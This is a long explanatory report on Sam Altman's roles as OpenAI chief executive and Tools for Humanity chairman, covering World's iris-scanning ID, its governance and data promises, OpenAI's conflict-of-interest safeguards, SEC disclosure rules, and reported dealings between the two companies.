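# Sam Altman's two roles: chief executive of OpenAI and chairman of Tools for Humanity

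## What Altman does at each company

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and co-founder and chairman of Tools for Humanity, a much smaller company that develops World (called Worldcoin until October 2024). World scans people's irises and gives them a credential they can use to prove online that they are human. Much of the demand for such proof comes from the spread of AI systems that can pass for people, and OpenAI builds some of the best known of these systems. Critics therefore say that one person should not lead both companies, but Tools for Humanity says there is no conflict.

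OpenAI is much larger than Tools for Humanity. OpenAI announced on July 31, 2026 that its models reach more than a billion active users, according to a notice the Australian news agency AAP carried. By then, World had verified about 18 million people.

### World, the Orb and WLD

To enrol, a person installs World App, the project's phone app, and goes to an Orb, a sphere with cameras in it. The Orb photographs the person's face and eyes to check that they are a living human. Software turns the pattern of the iris into a string of numbers, the iris code, and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If none match, the person gets a World ID. The project says the Orb encrypts its pictures, sends them to the person's phone and deletes its own copy. The project must keep the iris code in some form to detect anyone enrolling twice. Since May 2024 it has stored the codes with secure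 multi-party computation, a technique that splits data among several parties so that no single one can read it.

Suppose the same person then opens Tinder, a dating app that accepts World ID. Tinder requests a proof, and World App sends a cryptographic message showing that the account holder has a valid World ID, without sharing the person's name. This is called proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a real and unique human, without necessarily showing which one. In Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, Tiago Sada, chief product officer at Tools for Humanity, compares it to a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep bots out. People can now use a selfie or a government ID instead of an Orb scan. Each service decides how strong a check to require, and the Orb scan is the strongest.

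WLD is World's cryptocurrency token, which trades on public exchanges. In the letter launching the project in July 2023, Altman and Alex Blania, the chief executive of Tools for Humanity, called WLD a currency "received simply for being human" (Fortune, 2025). People who enrol receive some WLD where local law allows. Americans had to wait until spring 2025 because the project was wary of US regulators. The larger idea was a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone on earth, though nobody had yet specified which organisation would pay it. The project paired the token with the scan because such a scheme would fail if one person could collect payments under many names.

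The token matters less to the project's plans now. A strategy called "The Simple Plan", published in June 2026, relies on the usefulness of World ID for growth instead of token rewards, according to the cryptocurrency site Coinlive. The plan does not mention basic income, as the trade publication Biometric Update noted in *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*.

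### How the company began, and the case for it

In 2019 Altman and Max Novendstern emailed Blania, then studying physics at Caltech, and offered him work on a project involving universal basic income, according to Wikipedia's *Alex Blania*. Altman left the presidency of the startup accelerator Y Combinator that year. Novendstern had worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater and at Wave, a money-transfer startup. Ithildin's *Tools for Humanity Corp*, a page on a website that compiles public records, gives June 26, 2019 as the date of incorporation in Delaware, and the company also says 2019. Leo Schwartz's *Sam Altman's role 'not expected to change' at eyeball-scanning crypto startup Worldcoin* (Fortune, 2023) gives 2020 as the founding year, which looks like a mistake.

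Tools for Humanity's home page, *Building technology for humans in the age of AI*, credits only Blania and Altman, leaving out Novendstern. OpenAI's web page for a talk by Blania names all three men as co-founders of the protocol. According to Ithildin, Novendstern was president and chief financial officer at the time of the 2021 funding round and had left before the next round in 2022.

Over time, the project increasingly used AI to justify its work. As OpenAI's work advanced, Schwartz writes, Worldcoin began to present its scans almost as an AI safety check, a way to ensure that internet users are people. AI also became a reason for basic income. If machines take over jobs, somebody has to share out the gains, and Blania thought Worldcoin could help. By October 2024 the project had dropped "coin" from its name. It wanted to focus less on cryptocurrency and more on proving that users are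 human in a world full of bots, Axios (2024) reported. The company attributed the change to AI-made deepfakes getting better at mimicking people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin Gets a New Name, and New Hardware* (2024).

Altman opened "Lift Off", the project's launch event in April 2026, with what Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* called the familiar pitch that people need to be able to tell humans from AI to keep trusting what they meet online. Blania goes further. He told the interview show Sourcery in early 2026 that hunting bots is "a lost cause" because they keep getting better and cheaper, so websites will have to verify the humans instead. This reasoning holds up reasonably well, but it does not by itself show that verification must use an iris scan, or that the scanner must come from this company.

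### Two offices

Altman has been chief executive of OpenAI since 2019, although the board fired him in November 2023 and reinstated him a few days later. He speaks for the company in public, in Congress and in court.

Altman's role at Tools for Humanity is less clear. A chairman leads the board, which appoints and supervises the chief executive, but the title could involve anything from a few meetings a year to daily work at the company. The fullest description of his work comes from a Fortune article about the company's future, published the week OpenAI fired him. A source close to the matter told Fortune that Altman gave input on product design, joined all-hands meetings and appeared at public events such as the cryptocurrency conference Token 2049, but had no "day-to-day role". The source was anonymous, and a company spokesperson declined to comment. David Pakman of the investment firm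 CoinFund, speaking on the record, called Altman a "critical piece" of Worldcoin's development.

Blania's later remarks suggest that Altman is more involved than an occasional adviser. Around the renaming in October 2024, Blania reportedly said that Altman took part in decisions and spent a significant amount of time on World. In Sourcery's *Inside Sam Altman's "Proof of Human" Co. 'Tools for Humanity'*, he described weekly updates with Altman and said "we're both involved in the major decisions". Blania has a reason to play up the attention of a famous co-founder, which makes his account of the hours somewhat less reliable. His statement about major decisions is stronger evidence because he made it on the record as Tools for Humanity's chief executive.

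The company's regulatory filings are consistent with this. A US company that sells shares privately files a short notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), called a Form D, that names its directors and executive officers. Ithildin's *Tools for Humanity Corporation* summarises four of the company's filings. In 2021 the company listed Altman only as a director. From 2022 to 2024 it listed him as both an executive officer and a director. The last of these filings, from January 2024, also lists Blania and the chief legal officer, Thomas Scott, in both roles.

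Altman can be an "executive officer" and still have "no day-to-day role". The SEC's definition covers anyone who performs a policy-making function for a company, even if that person doesn't manage staff or come to the office. An active chairman who helps set strategy would fit. The filings stop in January 2024, so they don't show Altman's current formal status.

"Lift Off" shows the public side of the job. Altman and Blania were to host it together, but Blania was unexpectedly in hospital and Sada stood in for him. Altman gave the opening pitch, and employees of Tools for Humanity presented the new products.

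### What Altman stands to gain

Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly and draws a small salary there. In October 2026 he explained his lack of equity again, this time to Vanity Fair, as Dina (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*.

In May 2026, while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman acknowledged an indirect stake in the company through Y Combinator's investment, according to the newsletter Tech Brew. Tech Brew does not give the size of the stake. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that Altman had misled the Senate in 2023 by testifying that he held no equity. Altman's lawyers replied in a brief that Molo had made "unsubstantiated allegations".

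Even less is public about Tools for Humanity. Ithildin describes Altman's equity in the company as "not publicly disclosed". He probably has some, since founders usually keep shares in their companies. No figure is public for any WLD he may hold. The project reserved part of the token supply for investors and for people working at organisations that contribute to it, but no public breakdown shows whether Altman is among them.

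Outsiders cannot tell how large Altman's holding in Tools for Humanity is. If it is large, he could benefit financially more directly from an OpenAI decision that helped World than from one that helped only OpenAI. There is little financial concern if the holding is tiny.

Traders in WLD, Worldcoin's token, treated the two companies as linked when OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. The token fell by almost 10%, then rose by almost 40% as the board considered taking him back, Schwartz reported, though nothing about Worldcoin's iris scanning or Orbs had changed that weekend. One user on Worldcoin's chat server wrote that Altman and OpenAI were the only reason to trade the token. A single episode in a volatile market proves little about the long run.

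Before selling shares to the public, OpenAI would have to file an S-1, a document disclosing what its chief executive owns in the company and any sizeable deals with firms tied to him. The S-1 would not have to reveal how much of Tools for Humanity he owns. Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety work, according to *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026).

### The World Foundation

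Tools for Humanity built World, but the World Foundation, a nonprofit that the project set up in 2022, formally governs it. The company gave the foundation the protocol, the shared rules and software that World ID runs on, shortly before the public launch in July 2023. It also transferred its six patents to the foundation in March 2024, Ithildin reports. The foundation has no owners or shareholders, according to Biometric Update's *World rebrand comes with governance shuffle, promise of decentralized ownership*. It controls World Assets Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company that distributes WLD. Tools for Humanity, once the acknowledged parent, now asks the press to call it a "contributor". It supplies software, hardware and help with operations, and still owns and runs World App.

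The foundation and Tools for Humanity shared people from the start. At the end of 2023 the foundation had three directors. Schwartz found in *The Sam Altman–backed crypto project Worldcoin announces plans for decentralization* (2023) that two had been early employees of Tools for Humanity and that the third was not named online. Remco Bloemen, the foundation's head of protocol, had also come from the company. Altman was not on the board, which by October 2024 had four directors: Chris Waclawek, Phillip Sippl, Pascal Weinberger and an unnamed professional director in the Cayman Islands. Biometric Update found little public information about them, though the business database Crunchbase described Waclawek as an executive at Worldcoin.

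The foundation's documents describe a future in which holders of the project's voting rights make recommendations that the directors must carry out, within the limits of their legal duties. Blania would not give Schwartz a timetable for decentralisation. In 2023 the foundation depended on Tools for Humanity for the Orbs that World needs to work, because the company was their only manufacturer, even though it had published the designs.

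Eightco Holdings, a listed company that invests in WLD, has raised the same doubt. In a quarterly report of November 2025, it warned its shareholders of "a potential lack of meaningful separation" between the foundation and Tools for Humanity, a passage Ithildin quotes. In September 2026 Eightco held nearly 302 million WLD, about 8.3% of the tokens in circulation, and called this the largest publicly disclosed institutional holding in the world. Companies list many possible risks in such reports to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a finding of wrongdoing. Still, Eightco has a lot of money in WLD, and the warning was unlikely to raise its price.

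Altman has formal authority over the company but not over the foundation. How much this limits him depends on whether the foundation could refuse the company anything important, and there is no public evidence that it has.

### The company in late 2026

Tools for Humanity has many well-known partners but is adding few users. World counted 17.8 million verified people early in 2026, about 17.9 million in April and just over 18 million in July, and its goal is a billion. Roughly 1.1 million of its users were in North America, according to a Wall Street Journal figure that Axios cited in the spring.

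Use of the credential seems to be growing much faster. At "Lift Off", Sada said people had used their credentials 150 million times. By July, the foundation's figure was more than 475 million proofs, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). Either use tripled in three months or the two numbers count different things.

Besides Tinder, the partners World announced in April include Zoom, DocuSign, Okta, Shopify and the asset manager VanEck. Several of these partnerships were tests or plans at the time. DocuSign was testing World ID to check that a real person is behind a signature, and VanEck was testing an Orb in its office. Tinder reported more progress. Its product chief said that a check in Japan that used to take half an hour now takes two minutes.

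In June, Tools for Humanity laid off staff. Citing Business Insider, which broke the story, TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* reports that employees learned of the cuts from an internal email about a change of strategy. The email did not give the number affected. The company then employed more than 500 people, and the data firm PitchBook valued it at about $2.5 billion.

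"The Simple Plan," which came out at about the same time, keeps World ID free for individuals and charges a fee to apps that check whether a user is human. The company will cut back in most countries and concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. In the US, it wants deals with banks, other financial institutions and consumer brands, starting in San Francisco and New York, Biometric Update reported. Privacy regulators in several countries had already restricted the company's work, which presumably made the cutbacks easier to justify.

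On July 24, the World Foundation announced that it had raised $52.5 million by selling WLD. The investment firm Pantera Capital led the sale, and Bain Capital Crypto, Susquehanna Crypto, Selini Capital and Eightco also bought tokens, according to Dina (2026) in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*. The buyers cannot sell their tokens for a year. The money went to the foundation, not Tools for Humanity, but the stated purpose was to spread World ID, the product the company now depends on for its fees.

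## How the companies describe their separation, and who checks it

OpenAI and Tools for Humanity are separate companies with separate chief executives, and Tools for Humanity rejects the charge that Altman's two jobs conflict. OpenAI does not appear to have said how it keeps itself separate from Tools for Humanity. Neither company seems to have said publicly whether they share staff or investors, or what Altman may do for one while working for the other.

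### World's biometric data

Tools for Humanity has said much more about data. Some critics have suggested that World or Altman owns the scans the Orb takes of people. Liam Horne, an adviser to the World Foundation, told a cryptocurrency conference in May 2025 that the truth is "actually the complete opposite", according to CoinDesk's *World's Iris-Scanning Tech Misunderstood, Data Never Leaves Orb, Advisor Says* (2025). The headline's claim that data never leaves the Orb is wrong by the company's own account, which says the pictures are sent to the user's phone.

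World's *Frequently Asked Questions* contains the broadest promise. It states that neither the company nor the foundation has given or will ever give anyone data from Orb scans, including iris data. It also rules out selling personal data. If they keep this promise, OpenAI cannot get the scans from them.

Under Tools for Humanity's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since July 25, services that accept World ID never receive the face or eye images or the iris code. So if ChatGPT accepted World ID, OpenAI would learn that a user was a unique human but would not get the scan. The company concedes that some of the signals and metadata a service receives may count as personal data.

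Tools for Humanity uses some images to train its own AI models. Users can choose to share their Orb images and face photos to improve the software behind World ID. The company also recruits research volunteers. Its *Privacy Notice* (2026), which took effect on October 5, allows it to collect pictures of their irises and faces, passport data and sometimes video, and to keep these for up to seven years unless the volunteer asks for deletion. The company promises not to share the images with "anyone not working on the World Project". It gives access to its subsidiaries, its own staff who need the data, and service providers such as cloud companies.

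Neither privacy document mentions OpenAI. The promise to research volunteers would currently exclude OpenAI, but might not if OpenAI began working on World. Tools for Humanity can change its main privacy policy at any time, but must give advance notice of changes that affect users' rights.

According to a 2026 file at Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, a German subsidiary of Tools for Humanity has been the only data controller for Orb users in Spain since October 2025. A data controller is the organisation legally responsible for how personal data is used. For users in the United States, the controller is Tools for Humanity itself. The World Foundation no longer processes data. Responsibility for the data therefore lies with the company Altman chairs rather than the nonprofit foundation, where he has no seat.

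In the European Union, the Bavarian data protection authority supervises Tools for Humanity's compliance with privacy law. It could act if the company passed scans to OpenAI illegally, but it has no say over whether Altman favours one of his companies over the other.

OpenAI publishes a general account of the information it uses to develop its models, but it does not appear to have made a matching promise about World's data. The lack of a promise matters less if Tools for Humanity never hands over the data, because the data then can't end up in OpenAI's models. There is no public evidence that any of World's data has.

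### How a board handles a conflict

A person has a conflict of interest when an outside interest could sway how they carry out their duty to an organisation, so Altman could have one without having done anything wrong. Companies usually try to keep the conflicted person away from the decision rather than rule out every conflict, since experienced executives and directors tend to have other investments and posts.

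If OpenAI were considering World ID as a way to keep bots off ChatGPT, Altman would first tell OpenAI's board about his post at Tools for Humanity and any shares or WLD he holds. He would then recuse himself from the decision, so he would not negotiate or vote, and ideally he would say nothing to the employees who are comparing the products. Directors with no stake in Tools for Humanity would review the alternatives, ask whether an unrelated company would get the same price, and approve or reject the deal. The board of Tools for Humanity would need to follow the same steps, because Altman has duties there too.

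All of this depends on the disclosure, since directors cannot manage a conflict they don't know about. Recusal is also harder for a chief executive than for an ordinary director, because the employees who assess the deal work for him and usually know what he wants.

### OpenAI's safeguards

When OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Some who voted to remove him felt they could not tell how he might gain from deals he was making for OpenAI, because he had not properly disclosed his investments. This comes from an April 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, as summarised in Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026).

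Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, said on a podcast that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI startup fund, while "claiming to be an independent board member with no financial interest in the company", Quartz reported.

Neither account lists Tools for Humanity among the directors' worries. The directors must have known that Altman was its chairman, because the role was public and Worldcoin's launch four months before the firing was widely publicized. They may well not have known how much of Tools for Humanity he owned.

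After Altman returned, a new board adopted stricter conflict-of-interest policies and set up an audit committee. OpenAI never published the details. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, told the Journal around mid-2024 that a "fully independent audit committee" reviews all potential conflicts involving directors and officers. He also said Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments". Taylor called Altman "transparent" again in court in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*.

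Taylor is well placed to know, and his willingness to repeat the point in court makes it somewhat more credible. But his own board runs the system he is defending, and outsiders cannot judge whether Altman followed a policy they have not read. OpenAI has not said which interests Altman must declare, whether he may propose a deal he could not vote on, or whether the committee has ever looked at Tools for Humanity.

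Helion, a company trying to build a fusion power plant, provides the best evidence of how the rules work in practice. Altman's stake in it was worth $1.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). He testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. The two companies first signed an energy agreement in 2024. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it.

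Later, Altman proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times its previous one. He took no part in the formal decision. The Journal reported that some employees were still uneasy, and that some stayed out of an internal channel about the deal because they feared their messages might become evidence in a lawsuit.

OpenAI decided not to invest in Helion, so Altman did not get everything he wanted from the process. But OpenAI signed an agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, and Helion has since cited that contract to prospective investors. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 as the companies explored a larger deal.

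Altman's account of OpenAI's content partnership with Reddit, signed in May 2024, is more awkward for him. His Reddit holdings were worth more than $600 million when Reddit went public earlier that year. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, told him in court that he had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that the board was to approve any final terms and that other people were in the room with him. He called this a "well-discussed standard corporate recusal". But someone who negotiates a deal has not recused himself from it, even if other people approve the terms.

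If OpenAI treated World the way it treated Helion and Reddit, Altman could suggest a partnership and perhaps help negotiate it, as long as other directors made the final decision. Their decision would be a real check on the terms, but a much weaker one on whether OpenAI considered World ID at all or gave competing ID systems a fair look.

### Outside scrutiny in 2026

On May 8 the House Oversight Committee (2026), under its Republican chairman James Comer, wrote to Altman and quoted the Journal's article at length. Comer asked for a briefing from the OpenAI officer who oversees the audit committee. He also asked for all documents since 2015 about the audit committee and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies for directors and officers. The deadline was May 22. Comer did not ask Altman to testify, although The Decoder reported that Altman had to.

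Comer's letter discussed Helion but did not mention Tools for Humanity or World. His committee was investigating whether executives use nonprofits' money to raise the value of companies they partly own. Tools for Humanity would fit that description only if OpenAI had put money into it. OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions about the letter, according to Wieder's *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*. It is unclear whether the committee got the documents it sought.

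Four days after Comer's letter, ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to the SEC. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* lists all ten, though The Decoder counted six. Led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, they accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest" and asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings especially closely.

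The state officials who asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's public offering based their argument on pensions. Once OpenAI is listed and included in pooled investment funds, state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of its shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). Pensioners would then bear some of the cost of any deal that served Altman better than OpenAI. The SEC declined to comment to Reuters, and no public action by the agency has been reported. A larger group of 42 attorneys general opened an investigation of OpenAI in June, but it concerns user safety, data practices and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

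The most specific information came from the Musk trial, where Molo showed the court a list on May 12 of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, with their values at the end of 2025. The holdings totalled more than $2 billion. Besides Helion, they included stakes in the payments company Stripe ($633 million), the anti-ageing company Retro Biosciences ($258 million) and the chipmaker Cerebras ($3.2 million). The other companies were Lattice, Humane, Software Applications, Formation Bio and Reddit, whose shares Altman had sold by then.

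Tools for Humanity was not on the list, which was limited to companies that had dealt with OpenAI and in which Altman had a stake. The simplest explanation is that whoever compiled the list knew of no business between Tools for Humanity and OpenAI, but the omission alone doesn't settle whether the companies had dealt with each other or whether Altman had a stake. Musk's lawyers had strong reason to include Tools for Humanity if they could, so the omission is modest evidence that the two companies had completed no deal by then.

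The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The trial therefore did not settle whether Altman had put his own interests first.

### What OpenAI would have to disclose

OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had confidentially filed a draft S-1, the paperwork for a share listing, which SEC staff can review without the public seeing it. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it", the company said, adding that a listing might be a while off. In July an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) urged the SEC to ensure that investors understood OpenAI's unusual governance and its conflicts of interest. As of early December OpenAI does not appear to have published the S-1, so outsiders cannot tell whether it mentions Tools for Humanity.

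When OpenAI's S-1 comes out, it will have to follow the SEC's rule on related-party transactions, which are deals between a company and a person or firm closely tied to its leaders or owners. The rule is Item 404 of Regulation S-K, published in eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*. OpenAI must describe any deal worth more than $120,000 in which one of its directors or executive officers has a "direct or indirect material interest". The S-1 must include such deals from the last three full financial years and the current year so far, as well as any currently proposed.

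Any sizable contract between OpenAI and Tools for Humanity would exceed the rule's $120,000 threshold. At a hypothetical price of one cent each time Tools for Humanity checked a ChatGPT user with World ID, OpenAI would reach $120,000 after 12 million checks, because the rule adds up a series of similar payments. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, so checking little more than 1% of them once could be enough.

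Altman's position at Tools for Humanity could still keep the deal out of the S-1. Under the rule, he has no indirect material interest if his interest comes only from being a director of the other company, owning less than 10% of it, or both. For example, if he were only a director of Tools for Humanity and owned 6% of it, and nobody else at OpenAI owned any, OpenAI could pay the company $50 million a year without having to report it under this rule.

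If Altman owned 12% of Tools for Humanity, the exception would not apply. Nor would it apply if he owned 6% and another OpenAI executive owned 5%, because the rule combines the holdings of OpenAI's directors, executive officers, major shareholders and their close relatives. If he is an executive officer of Tools for Humanity, as the company listed him in its filings from 2022 to January 2024, the exception might not apply whatever the size of his stake, because his interest would come from more than a directorship and shares. The WLD token is not a share in Tools for Humanity, so if Altman holds a lot of it and the deal would raise its price, a lawyer could argue that his interest goes beyond what the rule exempts.

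Even without the exception, OpenAI would have to report the deal only if Altman's interest in it was material, meaning important to investors. It could also leave the deal out if competitive bidding had set the price. OpenAI would find it hard to justify leaving out a large contract awarded without bidding to a company that Altman co-founded and that relies on such fees.

A reportable deal would require OpenAI to disclose much of what is now private. The company would have to give the approximate value of the deal and of Altman's interest in it, and describe his position at Tools for Humanity and his ownership of it. It would also have to describe how it reviews such deals, which would give investors at least an outline of the safeguards that Taylor has been defending, and identify any deals that were not reviewed or broke its policy.

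The exception may already apply to OpenAI's investment in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup that Altman helped set up. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it was backing the company. Altman sits on its board but owns no equity in it, according to Business Today. If the board seat is his only interest, OpenAI might not have to list the investment as a related-party transaction, however large it is.

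Some favours would involve no payment, so OpenAI might have no dollar amount to report. For example, OpenAI could let people sign in to ChatGPT with World ID for free, which might bring World millions of users and add more to the value of Tools for Humanity than a year of fees.

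## Reported talks and dealings between the two companies

As of December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Tools for Humanity had not announced any agreement, and no news outlet appears to have reported a signed one. But Blania has spoken at OpenAI and talked publicly about working with it, and a small OpenAI team reportedly considered using the Orb. OpenAI has also invested in a startup that Altman and Blania helped found.

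Most of these contacts concern OpenAI using World ID. Tools for Humanity buying AI from OpenAI would matter much less. If it bought 500 ChatGPT subscriptions at a hypothetical $30 a month each, OpenAI would receive $180,000 a year, which is trivial for a company of its size, and Altman would gain almost nothing because he owns no OpenAI shares directly. The deal would be worrying only if OpenAI gave Tools for Humanity a special discount or early access to its models. Tools for Humanity may well be a paying customer, as many technology companies are, but neither company appears to have said so.

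If OpenAI required World ID from 1% of ChatGPT's users, it would send about 10 million people to World, which has taken years to verify 18 million. Tools for Humanity could also charge OpenAI for the checks. If Altman owns shares in Tools for Humanity, he would benefit from both the growth and the fees. Accepting World ID as one option among several would help Tools for Humanity less, since most people would probably pick the quickest check.

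### Blania's talk at OpenAI in 2023

Blania was the guest at the OpenAI Forum's last in-person event of 2023, where Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, interviewed him. The forum brings outside experts together with OpenAI staff. Blania talked about the three months since Worldcoin's July launch and about updates due in November, so the event was probably in October, a few weeks before the board fired Altman.

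Several Orbs stood outside the room. Brundage began by saying the conversation might help people decide whether to use the Orbs afterwards. OpenAI was therefore giving a company co-founded by its chief executive a chance to sign up OpenAI's guests, though the number of people involved must have been small.

OpenAI's published transcript doesn't label the speakers, but it's usually clear from context who is talking. Brundage asked about the potential for a partnership "between our companies". Blania suggested that they could research proof of personhood together, educate people about the options, experiment with democratic governance of AI, and test basic income payments on a small scale at first. World ID would presumably stop anyone from voting twice in the governance experiments.

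Blania needed a reminder of the remaining idea, "identity verification in your services, if that turns out to be a problem", which had come up in a conversation the day before. This idea matters most for the conflict claim, but he nearly forgot it, so it probably wasn't a pressing negotiation. The conversation the day before is also weak evidence of one, because an interviewer and a guest would normally talk before an event.

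A member of the audience, apparently an OpenAI employee, was more enthusiastic. The questioner said that people were abusing OpenAI's free computing power and that the company was struggling to tell real people from bots. "Being able to actually solve that problem would be immensely useful to us," the questioner said, then asked what it would cost to verify one person.

Blania put the cost at about $6 but said a service using World ID would not have to pay it. The project would cover it, in effect by handing out its own tokens to grow the network. Under those terms, OpenAI would have received free bot protection and World would have gained users. Tools for Humanity has since decided to charge apps for checks, Biometric Update reported in 2026, so the same arrangement today would probably also send money from OpenAI to Altman's other company.

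Basic income could involve far larger sums. Blania told another questioner that a company like OpenAI could decide to share a percentage of its revenue with all of Worldcoin's users. Worldcoin would supply only the means of paying them. If a company with $20 billion in annual revenue gave away 1% of it, or $200 million a year, World's 18 million verified people would each get about $11 a year. That is too little to serve as an income, but the $200 million would give people a strong reason to sign up with World.

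The event is the best documented contact between the two companies, since OpenAI published it and Blania spoke on the record. It shows that OpenAI staff saw a use for World ID and that Blania wanted them to adopt it. But Brundage, who ran policy research and did not buy software for OpenAI, did not commit the company to anything.

### What Blania said in 2024, and what the headlines made of it

In April 2024 Bloomberg asked Blania about a possible partnership with OpenAI. He replied, "There's some natural things in how we might and will work together" (Rowe, 2024, *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin eyeing partnerships with PayPal and OpenAI*). He said the company had nothing it was "ready to announce yet".

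The sentence is odd because it contains both "might," which leaves the question open, and "will," which settles it. Blania did not name a product, price or date. He said the company had held "conversations" with PayPal, but the published quotation about OpenAI does not mention any. A spokesperson for Tools for Humanity told Rowe it had nothing more to share, and OpenAI did not immediately respond.

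The headlines made this sound a little firmer. PYMNTS's *Worldcoin Explores Partnership With OpenAI Amid Regulatory Pressure* could suggest that work had begun. The Block's *Worldcoin's developer wants to partner with PayPal and OpenAI* was closer to the quotation because it described only what Tools for Humanity wanted. The Block's article added that, according to Bloomberg, the details were unclear and no concrete plans seemed to have emerged.

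Bankless' *How World Could Supercharge OpenAI's Social Ambitions*, written after OpenAI's interest in a social network became public, went further, saying that the two companies "were reportedly engaged in partnership discussions" in 2024. That may be true, and Blania's "yet" does suggest that he had something in mind. But the quotation shows only that Tools for Humanity was interested, and it badly needed good news because Spain and Portugal had both recently ordered Worldcoin to stop collecting people's data.

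In August 2024, Steven Adler and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI, Shrey Jain of Microsoft and many colleagues published *Personhood credentials*, a paper about digital credentials for proof of personhood. The paper resembles the research Blania had proposed at the Forum, but it was not a joint project of OpenAI and Tools for Humanity.

The paper could help World by making World's basic idea more respectable. But the paper's definition also covers credentials from governments and other institutions, and does not require biometrics. A government that let citizens prove they were human with a digital passport would be competing with World, and could cite the paper just as easily.

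Altman promoted the project at its relaunch event in October 2024, when Worldcoin became World. The event would have been an obvious place to announce a deal with OpenAI, but Biometric Update's *‘We need more Orbs. Lots more Orbs’* does not mention one. It describes a new Orb, a deepfake detection tool, a blockchain and a partnership with the delivery app Rappi to bring Orbs to people's homes. Whatever Blania had in mind in April was either not ready by October or had come to nothing.

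### Merge Labs

OpenAI has funded Merge Labs, a company that Blania co-founded, though not Tools for Humanity. Merge Labs is developing brain-computer interfaces, and its researchers hope to use methods such as ultrasound to avoid putting implants into brain tissue. The work began as a project at Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit research group, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

OpenAI announced on January 15, 2026 that it was taking part in Merge's seed round. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) lists six co-founders: the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, along with Blania, Sandro Herbig and Altman, who was acting "in a personal capacity". Like Blania, Herbig comes from Tools for Humanity, so half of Merge's founders have ties to that company.

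The round raised $252 million, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*. OpenAI did not disclose how much of that it contributed. Besides investing, it promised to work with Merge on AI models for science and other advanced tools.

Altman's financial interest in Merge looks limited. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that he would help found the company but not invest in it, and later reports said he has a board seat but no equity. Blania's interest is less clear. Founders normally own shares, and if Blania does, OpenAI's investment helped fund a company partly owned by the chief executive of Tools for Humanity. Altman chairs the board that supervises Blania, and the two have now started two companies together. Even without equity, Altman could want Merge to do well for Blania's sake or for his own reputation.

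OpenAI did not say who approved the investment or whether Altman stayed out of the decision. If the audit committee does the job Bret Taylor described, it should have reviewed the deal, but nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that it did.

None of this gives World any users or fees. Merge is relevant to whether Altman has a conflict of interest mainly because it shows that OpenAI is willing to fund a venture founded by both Altman and Blania, and to announce the investment without explaining how it handled Altman's role.

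### The humans-only social network

On January 28, two weeks after the Merge announcement, Forbes reported that an OpenAI team of fewer than ten people was developing a social network without bots. The team had considered making users prove they were human with either the Orb or Face ID, Apple's face recognition system. The project was at a very early stage, according to the opening of the Forbes story as reprinted in The News International's *OpenAI wants to create biometric social network to kill X’s bot problem* (2026).

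The Verge reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was working on a social network. Forbes later reported that the network might use World's Orb, citing unnamed people "familiar with the project." OpenAI declined to comment, according to the cryptocurrency news site HODL FM. World did not immediately respond to questions for The Block's *OpenAI social network could tap World's eyeball-scanning Orbs* (2026).

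Biometric Update's *World token surges but biometric social media network is mostly more noise* was sceptical and noted that neither company had confirmed any collaboration. That was correct, though the article wrongly called Altman the chief executive of World. The accounts of the Forbes story do not describe any talks between the companies. A few engineers at OpenAI could have listed the Orb as an option without contacting Tools for Humanity. But Forbes apparently had more than one source, and neither company denied the story.

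Face ID and the Orb do different jobs, as Blania had explained at the OpenAI Forum. Face ID compares the face in front of the phone with a single face stored on it. This helps show that the phone's owner is present, but someone with five phones could still open five accounts. World searches for duplicate iris codes, so it would catch that person at the second enrolment.

That search needs an extremely accurate measurement. A system that wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a million would be accurate enough to unlock a phone. But a new user checked against World's 18 million people would, on average, match about 18 of them by mistake, so the system could hardly ever tell whether someone was new. Blania argues that irises contain enough detail to avoid this problem, while faces and fingerprints don't.

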